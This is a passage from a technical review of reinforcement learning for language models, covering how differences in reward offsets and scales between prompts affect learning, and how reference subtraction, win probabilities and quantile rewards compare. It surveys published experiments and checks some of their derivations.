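The weights matter most when prompts pull a shared choice in opposite directions. Imagine a policy that can't learn when to add a warning, so it adds one with the same probability q to every answer. Let prompt A be the earlier question about Kentucky's capital and prompt B the one about the two medicines. If 95% of annotators prefer no warning on A and 60% prefer a warning on B, the reward gaps are 2.94 against warnings on A and 0.41 in favor of them on B. If both prompts are equally common, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is

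½(−2.94q + 0.41q) = −1.27q.

The best policy never adds a warning. Adding one is better only if B comes up more than 2.944/0.405 ≈ 7.3 times as often as A, which is about 88% of the samples. This calculation does not include how much harm a missing warning would do.

A policy that could treat the prompts separately would warn on B and not on A, however often each appeared. A KL penalty makes the result less extreme but doesn't remove the conflict. With β = 1 and a reference policy that adds warnings half the time, the shared policy adds them to 22% of answers on both prompts. Separate policies would add them to 5% of answers on A and 60% on B.

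A large language model can easily tell these two prompts apart, but an update for one prompt still changes weights that affect the other. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the expected reward on the two prompts. A small step along the combined gradient changes the expected reward on B in proportion to

f(B)‖g_B‖² + f(A)⟨g_A, g_B⟩.

*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) uses the same first-order argument for training on several domains, where learning on one prompt helps another if the inner product of their gradients is positive and hurts it if the inner product is negative. If A and B are equally common and their gradients would have the same length with equal gaps, the step makes the policy worse on B whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.41/2.94 = −0.14. With equal gaps, the step could never make the policy worse on B. A large difference in scale can therefore make the policy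 worse on the prompt with the smaller scale even when the gradients conflict only mildly.

### Evidence that a low spread slows learning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a limit on how much one prompt can contribute to the gradient. For rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇E_y[r(x, y)]‖ ≤ 6Lγ(x) · σ(x)^(2/3),

where σ(x) is the reward spread, L is the length of the response, and γ(x) is the maximum sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights. If the spread falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. It applies even if the policy's average reward is far from the best possible. PPO has the same limit at the start of each iteration, before the policy has moved away from the one that generated the responses.

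Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so low-spread prompts still contribute little compared with the others. Raising the learning rate has the same drawback.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues then used PPO to train GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a spread near zero even though their rewards were low. The correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA (answering questions about stories) and 0.46 on ToTTo (describing tables). When the models trained on example answers instead of with PPO, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

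Prompts with a low spread may also be hard to learn because the policy needs many samples to find a good response. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. They first taught each classifier several random labels per example, then rewarded one label with 1 and all others with −1. If the classifier had already learned the rewarded label, the spread was large and reinforcement learning soon reached a high reward. If the label was new, the spread was small and reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward in a reasonable time. Supervised learning quickly succeeded on both kinds of example.

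The score gap was 2 in all these classifier experiments, so the low spread came from good outputs being rare. The same seems true of NarrativeQA and ToTTo, where the untrained model often continued the text instead of doing the task. These results are therefore better evidence about rare good responses than about reward models that compress the scores on some prompts. For linear models with orthonormal inputs, which keep examples from interfering with each other, Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove that learning takes time at least proportional to 1/σ². The two-response example shows the same pattern when the better response is rare.

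The remedy, training on example answers before PPO, also addresses rarity. On NarrativeQA, it raised the reward from 0.101 with PPO alone to 0.537, whereas learning rates 10 to 1,000 times higher without it gave 0.012 to 0.053. In one test, using only 1% of the labeled prompts and 40% of the steps in this first phase led to 96% of the reward that followed the full phase.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

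Spread measures how far apart a reward model scores responses, whereas accuracy depends only on how it ranks them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises by a factor of ten. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's scores.

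They also prove that, for policies with a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than all the others.

Their main experiment treated scores from ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback's responses and the initial policy's own responses, all labeled by ArmoRM. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an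 open language model, with RLOO.

| Reward used for training | Average variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
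| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with smaller gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including an artificial model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

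High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest gains in its own scores, but those gains did not lead to higher true rewards. In the main experiment, the true reward also leveled off sooner in long runs with learned reward models, and sometimes fell.

Multiplying all scores by a constant raises their variance, but Razin, Wang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the trends. They note that it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates. Scaling every score equally leaves each prompt's share of the reward gradient unchanged. The team's experiments compare reward models by average variance over all prompts, so they support the link between reward spread and learning speed but don't measure how a single reward model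 divides learning among prompts.

### PopArt and games with different scores

Researchers met a similar problem when they trained one agent to play many video games, because points in one game aren't comparable to points in another. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which rescales an agent's learning targets during training. In the paper's experiments, typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude across Atari games. Clipping rewards and errors reduced this range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt without clipping reduced it to less than two.

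*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to a single agent that learns all the games at once. The size of the agent's updates is proportional to the size of its returns, the total discounted rewards it collects, so games with large returns dominate the shared network. Clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 helps, but games that give rewards more often still produce larger returns. Clipping also teaches the agent to collect rewards often, even if a few large ones would be worth more.

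PopArt keeps a running mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of the returns in each game i. If G is the return and n_i(s) the critic's normalized prediction in state s, the policy update is proportional to

[(G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s)] ∇ log π(action | s).

When μ_i and σ_i change, PopArt also adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Otherwise the critic would have to relearn them after every change.

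The table shows the effect of adding PopArt to IMPALA, a system that trains one network on experience from many parallel copies of the games. On each game's scale, a random player scores 0% and a human scores 100%. The Atari results are medians over 57 games, and the DeepMind Lab results are means over 30 tasks in 3D environments, with each task's score capped at 100%.

| Benchmark | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
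|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab, test | 58.4% | 72.8% |

PopArt also gives the critic a separate output for each game, which adds capacity. A control agent with these outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA on Atari, so the gains came from rescaling. The experiment is strong evidence that differences in reward scale can stop a shared policy from learning some of its tasks.

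Later results are more mixed. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which rescales the critic's errors instead of its targets, reports that PopArt did almost as well as this method overall but had a far lower median score. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), researchers multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by 0.001, 1 and 1,000. PopArt raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 at the largest scale, but at the smallest, agents with and without PopArt both did about as well as random play.

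PopArt doesn't carry over directly to prompts. An agent plays each game many times, so it can estimate the game's mean and standard deviation, but a language model may see a prompt only once or a few times. The human and random scores also give all games a common scale for judging the result, and preference data don't provide such a scale for prompts.

Developers of language models have instead applied the idea to whole tasks. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that subtracts each task's mean advantage and divides by the task's standard deviation. This stops a task from dominating just because its advantages are larger, but it rescales every prompt within a task in the same way, so differences in scale between those prompts remain.

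### Gradient shares in language models

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured how much different tasks contribute to the gradient. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO, sampling all tasks equally often. Random noise inflates the measured length of a gradient, so they split each batch in half and took the inner product of the two halves' gradients, which estimates the squared length without this bias.

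In a mixture of programming, arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and financial questions, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times as large as for mathematics. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared gradient norm for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the others. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, which is like giving arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

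The larger gradients didn't lead to more learning. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic improved the least in the second half of training. When the researchers sampled tasks with large gradients more often, Qwen-7B's average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the first mixture and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the second. Qwen-3B's average on the second mixture rose slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%.

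Reward scale can't easily explain these differences, because every task used the same rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, and GRPO then normalized the advantages. Larger advantages tended to come with larger gradients within a task, but not between tasks. A prompt's contribution also depends on how much the probabilities of its responses change when the weights change, so prompts with equal reward scales can still contribute unequally to the gradient.

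Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) blame reward scale more directly. In *MedGRPO*, they trained a model to interpret medical videos and found that training collapsed without their normalization. They attribute the collapse to differences between datasets, such as a median accuracy score of 0.5 for locating instruments in one dataset and 0.12 in another. But GRPO already removes differences in the mean and standard deviation between groups. Their method passes each score through a logistic curve fitted to its dataset, which also changes the relative sizes of gaps within a group. The collapse could therefore have a cause other than unequal scales.

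In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine kinds of long-document tasks with different reward metrics, such as exact match for short answers and word overlap for summaries. They argue that metrics with higher variance contribute disproportionately large gradients. Their method divides advantages by a typical within-prompt standard deviation for the whole task, so prompts in the same task keep their differences in spread. It also gives more weight to correct answers on hard prompts. Together, these changes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 62.2 with ordinary GRPO to 63.0.

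In *ReCal*, Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide which other language models should help answer a question. Their method gives more weight to prompts with a larger reward spread, which they consider more informative, and then normalizes the advantages within each dataset. It averaged 48.1% exactly correct answers, compared with 41.4% for an earlier system trained with reinforcement learning. They also changed the reward's components and normalized each one separately, so the improvement can't be credited to equal scales between datasets.

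*Two is better than one* (2026) contains a clearer example of scale affecting the gradient. It combines a reward for agreement among a model's answers with a reward for the model's certainty. When the researchers added the two before normalizing, the certainty reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient for each token as the agreement reward did. Both rewards applied to the same response, so this result doesn't show how learning is divided among prompts.

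Research on interference has mostly looked at the direction of gradients. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that mixed training did worse than training on one domain at a time in mathematics, chat and instruction following. Gradients were broadly aligned in 9 of 16 replicates, but performance on a task still fell substantially in some of these. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the cosine between the mathematics and question answering gradients stayed near zero for the whole model, even though mathematics performance later fell. Individual parts of the network showed consistent conflict or cooperation. *Harmony in Diversity* found that helpful and harmful interactions between prompts nearly canceled out on average. An average near zero can therefore hide conflicts that matter for particular prompts.

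None of these language-model experiments isolates the effect of reward scale on how prompts share learning. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training prompts, warns that prompts with numerically larger rewards may get too much priority but leaves a closer study to future work. Researchers could test this with RLOO by tripling both the reward and the KL coefficient on a random half of the prompts. This would leave each prompt's optimal policy unchanged but give that half three times the effective weight. They could then compare progress on the two halves, and compare these results with a run that samples the scaled half three times as often, to measure how much learning the extra weight shifts to the scaled half.

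## What does subtracting a reference response's score achieve?

Developers can remove a prompt's offset without a critic by measuring each response against another response to the same prompt. They obtain k reference responses, written by the reference policy, another model or a person, and score them with the same reward model. They then subtract the average of those scores from the score of every new response:

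r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ_j r(x, y_j).

If r(x, y) = a(x)u(x, y) + δ(x), the offset δ(x) appears in both terms and cancels. What remains is

r_c(x, y) = a(x) · [u(x, y) − ū(x)],

where ū(x) is the average quality of the references. The cancellation is exact whether the references are good or bad, but the prompt scale a(x) stays as it was. In the earlier example, prompt B's responses scored 7 and 5 under one set of offsets and −3 and −5 under another. With the weaker response as the reference, they score 2 and 0 in both cases. Prompt A's responses score 1 and 0, so the gap on B is still twice the gap on A.

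### Where a gain could come from

If developers score the references before the policy samples its response, the amount they subtract is a baseline. As proved earlier, subtracting it changes neither the expected gradient nor the optimal policy.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that recent pipelines often replace the critic with group-based methods such as RLOO and GRPO. In these methods, subtracting a reference response's score doesn't change the updates, because it shifts every reward in a prompt's group by the same amount.

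PPO leaves more room for a benefit. The subtraction reduces noise until the critic has learned the offsets, and it also interacts with other steps in the pipeline:

- Global normalization divides by a smaller number. With offsets of ±5 and a reward spread of 0.5, one sampled reference per prompt lowers the overall standard deviation from 5.0 to 0.71. The KL penalty then weighs about a seventh as much relative to the reward.
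- Clipping does less damage. Limits of −5 and 5 remove the gap between scores of 7 and 5, but not the gap between 2 and 0.
- Discounting no longer turns offsets into a preference about length. If γ is below 1, even an accurate critic can't correct this preference, because the discount changes which response earns the most.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested subtraction alone, using PPO on a helpfulness task. It performed the same as the raw reward, which they explain by noting that subtraction leaves the optimum unchanged. Their runs also lasted 20,000 steps, which gave the critic plenty of time to learn the offsets. The gains described earlier came only when they combined subtraction with a log-sigmoid transformation.

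### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. Before PPO starts, the reference policy generates up to five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. PPO's reward, called the contrastive reward, is the new response's score minus the mean of these scores. Generating the references in advance avoids slowing down reinforcement learning.

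They trained Llama 7B models on HH-RLHF, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and a safety dataset called PKU, from which they kept 95,000 training pairs. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Three human annotators then judged the ties by majority vote. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate against ordinary PPO, in percentage points.

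| Test | GPT-4 alone, k = 5 | With annotators, k = 1 | With annotators, k = 3 | With annotators, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH harmlessness | 11.0 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| HH helpfulness | 9.8 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Summaries | 27.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| PKU safety | 7.1 | Not reported | Not reported | 6.1 |

The first three tests used 100 prompts each, so the margins in annotators' judgments have standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points. The advantage over PPO is probably real on these tests, but the differences between neighboring values of k could be due to chance. The paper also gives the helpfulness margin as 23.0 in one place and 18.5 in another, and its shares of wins, ties and losses on summaries add up to 103%.

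The size of the improvement differed between two public reward models. PairRM ranked the contrastive policy above PPO on 75.5% to 77.2% of prompts in all three datasets. UltraRM-13B ranked it above PPO on 74.0% of prompts for summaries, but only 54.4% for HH-RLHF and 51.8% for PKU. With 500 prompts, 51.8% is indistinguishable from a tie.

Shen and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct. On the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, the model trained with the contrastive reward scored 6.90 and the PPO model scored 6.88. On RED-EVAL, which tests whether models can be tricked into giving harmful answers, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive-reward model, 11.6% against the PPO model and 47.2% against the starting model.

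### Testing the explanation

Shen and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about rewards that are either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the probability that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, and c₁ the probability that it gives a good response a 0. They derive

E[r − r_ref] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_ref) · [2P(good) − 1],

where P(good) is the probability that the new response is good. From the three factors they conclude that the contrastive reward gives less influence to prompts where the reward model is unreliable, encourages responses that differ from the reference, and puts less weight on hard prompts.

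The raw reward already has the property they attribute to the first factor. Its expected value is

E[r] = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(good),

so if the error rates are constant, the gradient is (1 − c₀ − c₁) times the gradient of P(good). Reward model errors shrink a prompt's influence with or without a reference. The other two factors can't affect the expected gradient either, because the reference's score doesn't depend on the policy.

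The equation itself fails in a simple case. Suppose the reward model makes no errors, and the new response and the reference are independent samples from the same policy, which answers well 80% of the time. Both have an expected reward of 0.8, so the expected difference is zero. But the right-hand side is 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19. The proof assumes that the probability of the two rewards differing is the same whether the new response is good or bad. Here, they differ 20% of the time when the new response is good and 80% when it is bad.

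Their remaining explanation, lower variance, agrees with the baseline argument. However, they also changed the size of the rewards. Their PPO code divided rewards by a running standard deviation, which kept growing, so the rewards shrank. They found that removing this division improved performance, but don't say whether the ordinary PPO runs kept it. They then multiplied the contrastive reward by the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward.

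This multiplier changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the raw rewards average 3 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, the multiplier is 6, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by 6. The multiplier also reintroduces the arbitrary zero point that the subtraction removed. Adding 10 to every raw score would raise the multiplier to 26, and a raw average of −3 would make it −6, so training would favor the worse responses. The multiplier can be very large early in training, when the contrastive rewards average close to zero because the policy still resembles the one that generated the references.

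The reported PPO settings may also have contributed to the gains. Shen and colleagues list γ as 0.95 and λ as 1, the reverse of the values used in the examples above. If those values are listed correctly, offsets affected the response length that PPO favored, and subtracting references reduced this effect. Response lengths could have shown whether this happened, but their tables don't include them. A cleaner experiment would use γ = 1 and the same reward multiplier in both runs.

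### References inside a nonlinear reward

A nonlinear function of the difference from a reference does change the objective. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, warn that reward model scores may not be comparable between prompts and replace them with a calibrated reward:

R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The reference y_ref is either an existing good answer, such as the example answer from fine-tuning or the preferred response in a labeled pair, or a response that the reference policy generates before training. The calibrated reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response beats the reference. Raising the new response's score from 0 to 1 point above the reference's therefore increases the reward by 0.23, but raising it from 4 to 5 points above increases the reward by only 0.011.

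Removing the offset also matters for the rest of their method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO). Judges, which are programs or language models, check each response for problems such as a wrong answer to a math problem. In the policy gradient version of CGPO, a response that fails a check gets a reward of 0, and the reward of every other response is multiplied by

max{1 − log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] / KL_max, 0},

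which falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If an offset gave an acceptable response a raw score of −3, failing the check would earn more than passing it. Moving away from the reference policy would also bring the −3 closer to zero, so training would encourage the drift it should prevent. Subtracting a reference isn't enough, because any response worse than the reference would still have a negative score. The logistic function makes every reward positive.

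This version has no critic and subtracts one average for the whole batch. That average can't remove offsets that differ between prompts, so calibration also prevents a lot of noise that a critic or a leave-one-out baseline would otherwise have to remove.

Another version of CGPO picks the highest-scoring acceptable response to each prompt and trains the policy to make it more likely, weighting each prompt by that response's calibrated reward. The weight is 0.5 when the response scores the same as the reference and approaches 1 when it scores far higher. Prompts with weak references can therefore get up to twice the weight of prompts whose references match the policy's best response.

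Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B on five kinds of task for 600 steps.

| Benchmark | PPO | CGPO, policy gradient | CGPO, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval (programming, no examples in the prompt) | 0.006 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

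CGPO also used judges, separate reward models for different tasks and separate settings for each task, whereas PPO used a single reward model for everything. The calibrated reward did not prevent the collapse in programming by itself. When the researchers removed only the judges from the policy gradient version, its programming scores also fell sharply after about 180 steps. They did not test CGPO without calibration, so calibration's contribution is unknown.

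*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed references to train a model for emotional support. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes answers of varying quality, and those rated 3 out of 5 become the references. The policy receives an empathy reward of 1 only if a judge model ranks its response above the reference. *Echo-N1* also discards prompts on which the policy already beats the reference reliably, because almost every response to them would receive the same reward.

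They separately tested WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each response a score. The policy began writing extremely long responses after about 3,000 samples when trained on raw scores, and after about 4,000 when trained on the probability of beating a fixed reference. The experiments used GRPO and a variant called DAPO, which both compare rewards within a prompt, so subtracting the reference's score can't explain the delay. If the delay wasn't chance, it must come from converting scores to probabilities. Rewarding only whether the response beat the reference delayed the long responses further.

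### The noise in a sampled reference

A sampled reference may be unusually good or bad for its prompt. Suppose the new response and k references are independent samples from the same policy, with reward spread σ. The variance of the difference is then

Var(r_c) = σ² + σ²/k = σ²(1 + 1/k).

Subtracting a single reference's score leaves twice the variance that would remain if we knew the prompt's mean score exactly. Three references add only a third of that variance, and five add a fifth. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and rewards of 1 and 0, the update with k references has a standard deviation of 0.25/√k for any offset, which is 0.25 with one reference and 0.11 with five.

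Whether this noise is worth adding depends on how much typical scores vary between prompts. The table gives the standard deviation of rewards over all prompts when the reward spread is 0.5, half the prompts have a positive offset, and the other half have a negative one.

| Amount subtracted | Offsets of ±5 | Offsets of ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.02 | 0.58 |
| One sampled reference | 0.71 | 0.71 |
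| Mean of five references | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exact mean for the prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Subtracting a single reference's score removes nearly all the unwanted variance when the offsets are large. When they are small, it increases the variance, and at least three references are needed to reduce it. This may be why Shen and colleagues found little benefit from a single reference on helpfulness and summaries.

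If the critic can predict a prompt's offset from the prompt's text, subtracting a sampled reference's score replaces that offset with an error that the critic can't predict on a new prompt. When references are sampled before training, the error is fixed for each prompt, so the critic can learn it only if prompts repeat.

Nonlinear rewards are more sensitive to which reference response is sampled, because errors in the reference no longer average out. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0. Their calibrated rewards differ by 0.23 if the sampled reference scores 0, by 0.07 if it scores 3, and by 0.03 if it scores −3. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reduces this sensitivity by averaging the probability of beating each of several references.

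### Choosing the reference

With plain subtraction, the choice of reference affects the noise and the meaning of zero, but not the optimal policy.

| Reference | Meaning of a zero score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Canned refusal | As good as declining to answer | Far below most answers to ordinary questions |
| One sample from the reference policy | As good as one of its random answers | Sampling noise |
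| Greedy response, built from the most probable token at each step | As good as that particular answer | May be better or worse than a typical answer |
| Mean of several samples | As good as the average answer | Cost of generating and scoring them |
| High quantile | As good as one of its better answers | Needs many samples or a trained predictor |
| Human-written answer | As good as that person's answer | Quality varies between writers |

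Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response for harmlessness, where a refusal is good enough. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt, assuming a normal distribution. They wanted a high but achievable reference because their transformed reward flattens above it. This percentile would be less suitable as a baseline for plain subtraction. It lies about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the typical response would score −0.52 on a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 and −3.1 on one with a standard deviation of 3.

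References from the starting model also become outdated as the policy improves. In the earlier Gaussian example, the mean score rises much more on prompts with a large spread, so average rewards would eventually differ widely between prompts if the reference were fixed. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by using the current policy's own responses. Shen and colleagues suggest a second round of training with references from the improved policy.

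After subtraction, a score of zero can also represent different levels of quality on easy and hard prompts. If the reference answers an arithmetic question perfectly, another perfect answer scores zero, but if the reference response to a difficult proof question is nonsense, an attempt that gets half the steps right may score 2. Subtraction rewards improvement over the reference, so comparing these scores across prompts would rank the flawed proof above the correct arithmetic. This may partly explain the loss of quality that *Poolwise* found after centering, which removes real differences in quality between prompts along with the offsets.

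Raw scores can't easily show which prompts are hard. Shen and colleagues found that contrastive rewards helped most on prompts they describe as challenging, where the starting model's responses had low average scores. But a low average can come from poor answers or from a low offset, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

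## Do win rates and quantiles against a reference put prompts on one scale?

Subtracting a reference response's score removes a prompt's offset but not its scale. Two other rewards also compare a new response with references, but express the result as a number between 0 and 1. The win probability against a single reference is the reward that Xu and colleagues used:

w(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

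The quantile reward is the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the new one:

q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) < r(x, y)), where y′ is a random response from π_ref(· | x).

The prompt offset cancels from both the win probability and the quantile. The win probability becomes σ(a(x)[u(x, y) − u(x, y_ref)]), which still contains the prompt scale a(x). The quantile depends only on which of two scores is higher, so multiplying both by the same positive a(x) doesn't change it. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the quantile reward unchanged.

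The table shows the standard deviation of each reward over the reference policy's responses, assuming that response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the reference used for the win probability is of average quality.

| Prompt scale | Raw score | Win probability | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

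Win probabilities can't exceed 1, so the spread grows by a factor of only 1.8 between scales of 1 and 3. At small scales the logistic function is almost a straight line, so the spread stays nearly proportional to the scale.

A quantile is a win rate according to a judge who always picks the higher-scoring response. If we average the win probability over many references and let the scale grow without bound, each comparison becomes a certain win or loss, and the average becomes the quantile.

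### Win probabilities from a judge model

Some reward models produce win probabilities directly. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and writes which is better, sometimes after explaining its reasoning. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a policy with one. The current policy writes a greedy response as the reference, and the reward for a sampled response is the probability that the reward model picks it over the greedy one. The reference changes with the policy, so a reward of 0.5 represents a different standard as training proceeds.

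Wang, Zhu and colleagues object that these probabilities often collapse to nearly 0 or 1 when the judge reasons first. Two responses that both beat the greedy one then get almost the same reward, even if one is much better. The probabilities also reflect the judge's confidence, which may not match human preferences, so a prompt on which the judge is confident has a large scale whether or not people would agree with the verdict.

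Their own method uses only the judge's choice of winner and builds rewards from ranks within a training batch or from comparisons with a few stored responses. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3% and the score on Arena-Hard v2 from 8.0% to 11.2%. They designed it for algorithms such as GRPO, which already divides each prompt's advantages by their standard deviation. With GRPO, the improvement must therefore come from how the rewards order and space the responses to one prompt, not from putting prompts on a common scale.

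### The same optimum on every prompt

Suppose no two responses to a prompt have the same score. A response sampled from the reference policy then has a quantile below t with probability t, because a quantile below t means that the response is in the lowest-scoring fraction t of that policy's responses. The quantile reward is therefore uniform on [0, 1] under the reference policy for every prompt.

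The optimal policy multiplies this uniform density by exp(q/β), which gives

- normalizing constant: Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1)
- mean quantile: 1 / (1 − e^(−1/β)) − β
- divergence: KL = (mean quantile)/β − log Z.

For every prompt, β = 0.25 gives a Z of 13.4, a mean quantile of 0.77 and a divergence of 3.075 − 2.595 = 0.48 nats. The optimal policy's response therefore outscores the reference policy's 77% of the time. In the earlier Gaussian example, by contrast, raw scores with spreads of 1 and 3 led to divergences of 0.5 and 4.5 nats under a single β.

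In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out that this makes values of β comparable between domains. For small β, they interpret the optimal policy as roughly equivalent to sampling N = 1/β + 1 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best. With β = 0.1, the mean quantile is 0.90 for the optimal policy and 0.92 for the best of 11 samples.

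QRPO also uses the fact that quantile rewards give every prompt the same known Z. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the optimal policy's β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] equals the reward minus β log Z(x). When Z is known, developers can train a policy by regressing this log-ratio toward its target one response at a time, without a critic or a second response. With raw rewards, they would have to estimate Z(x) for every prompt. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculate that a reasonable estimate needs about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt for Gaussian rewards with a spread of 1 and β = 0.1. With quantile rewards and the same β, β log Z is 0.77, so training initially makes a response more likely only if it ranks in the top 23% of the reference policy's responses to that prompt.

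### Estimating quantiles from a stored bank

Nobody knows the exact distribution of a prompt's scores, so developers estimate it before training. They sample n responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and store the scores. During training, a new response's estimated quantile is the share of stored scores for that prompt that fall below its own score. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) call this step reference calibration in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. It added at most 5% to their training time, and later runs can reuse the stored scores.

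If the true quantile is q, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n).

| Stored responses | Error at q = 0.5 | Error at q = 0.9 | New reference-policy responses that beat the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1% |

Balashankar and colleagues store 100 responses per prompt. With that many, a bound they cite implies a 95% probability that the error is below 0.14 for all possible responses to a prompt at once. The errors don't average out over repeated visits to a prompt, because the stored responses stay the same throughout training.

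The last column of the table matters more as the policy improves. A response at the 99th percentile beats all 20 stored responses 82% of the time, and no better response can then get a higher reward. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the policy is much better than the reference, and suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training.

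They also varied the number of stored responses per prompt. When they trained on the reference policy's own responses, storing more improved the results. When they trained on responses from a stronger model, one to three stored responses were enough, because most of the stronger model's responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference policy wrote. Their main runs used one stored response per prompt on one dataset and three on the other. With only one, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the new response beat the stored one.

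### Tied scores

The distribution is no longer uniform when many responses have the same score. Suppose a program either passes its tests or fails them, and the reference policy's programs pass with probability p. The reward gap between passing and failing then depends on how we count ties.

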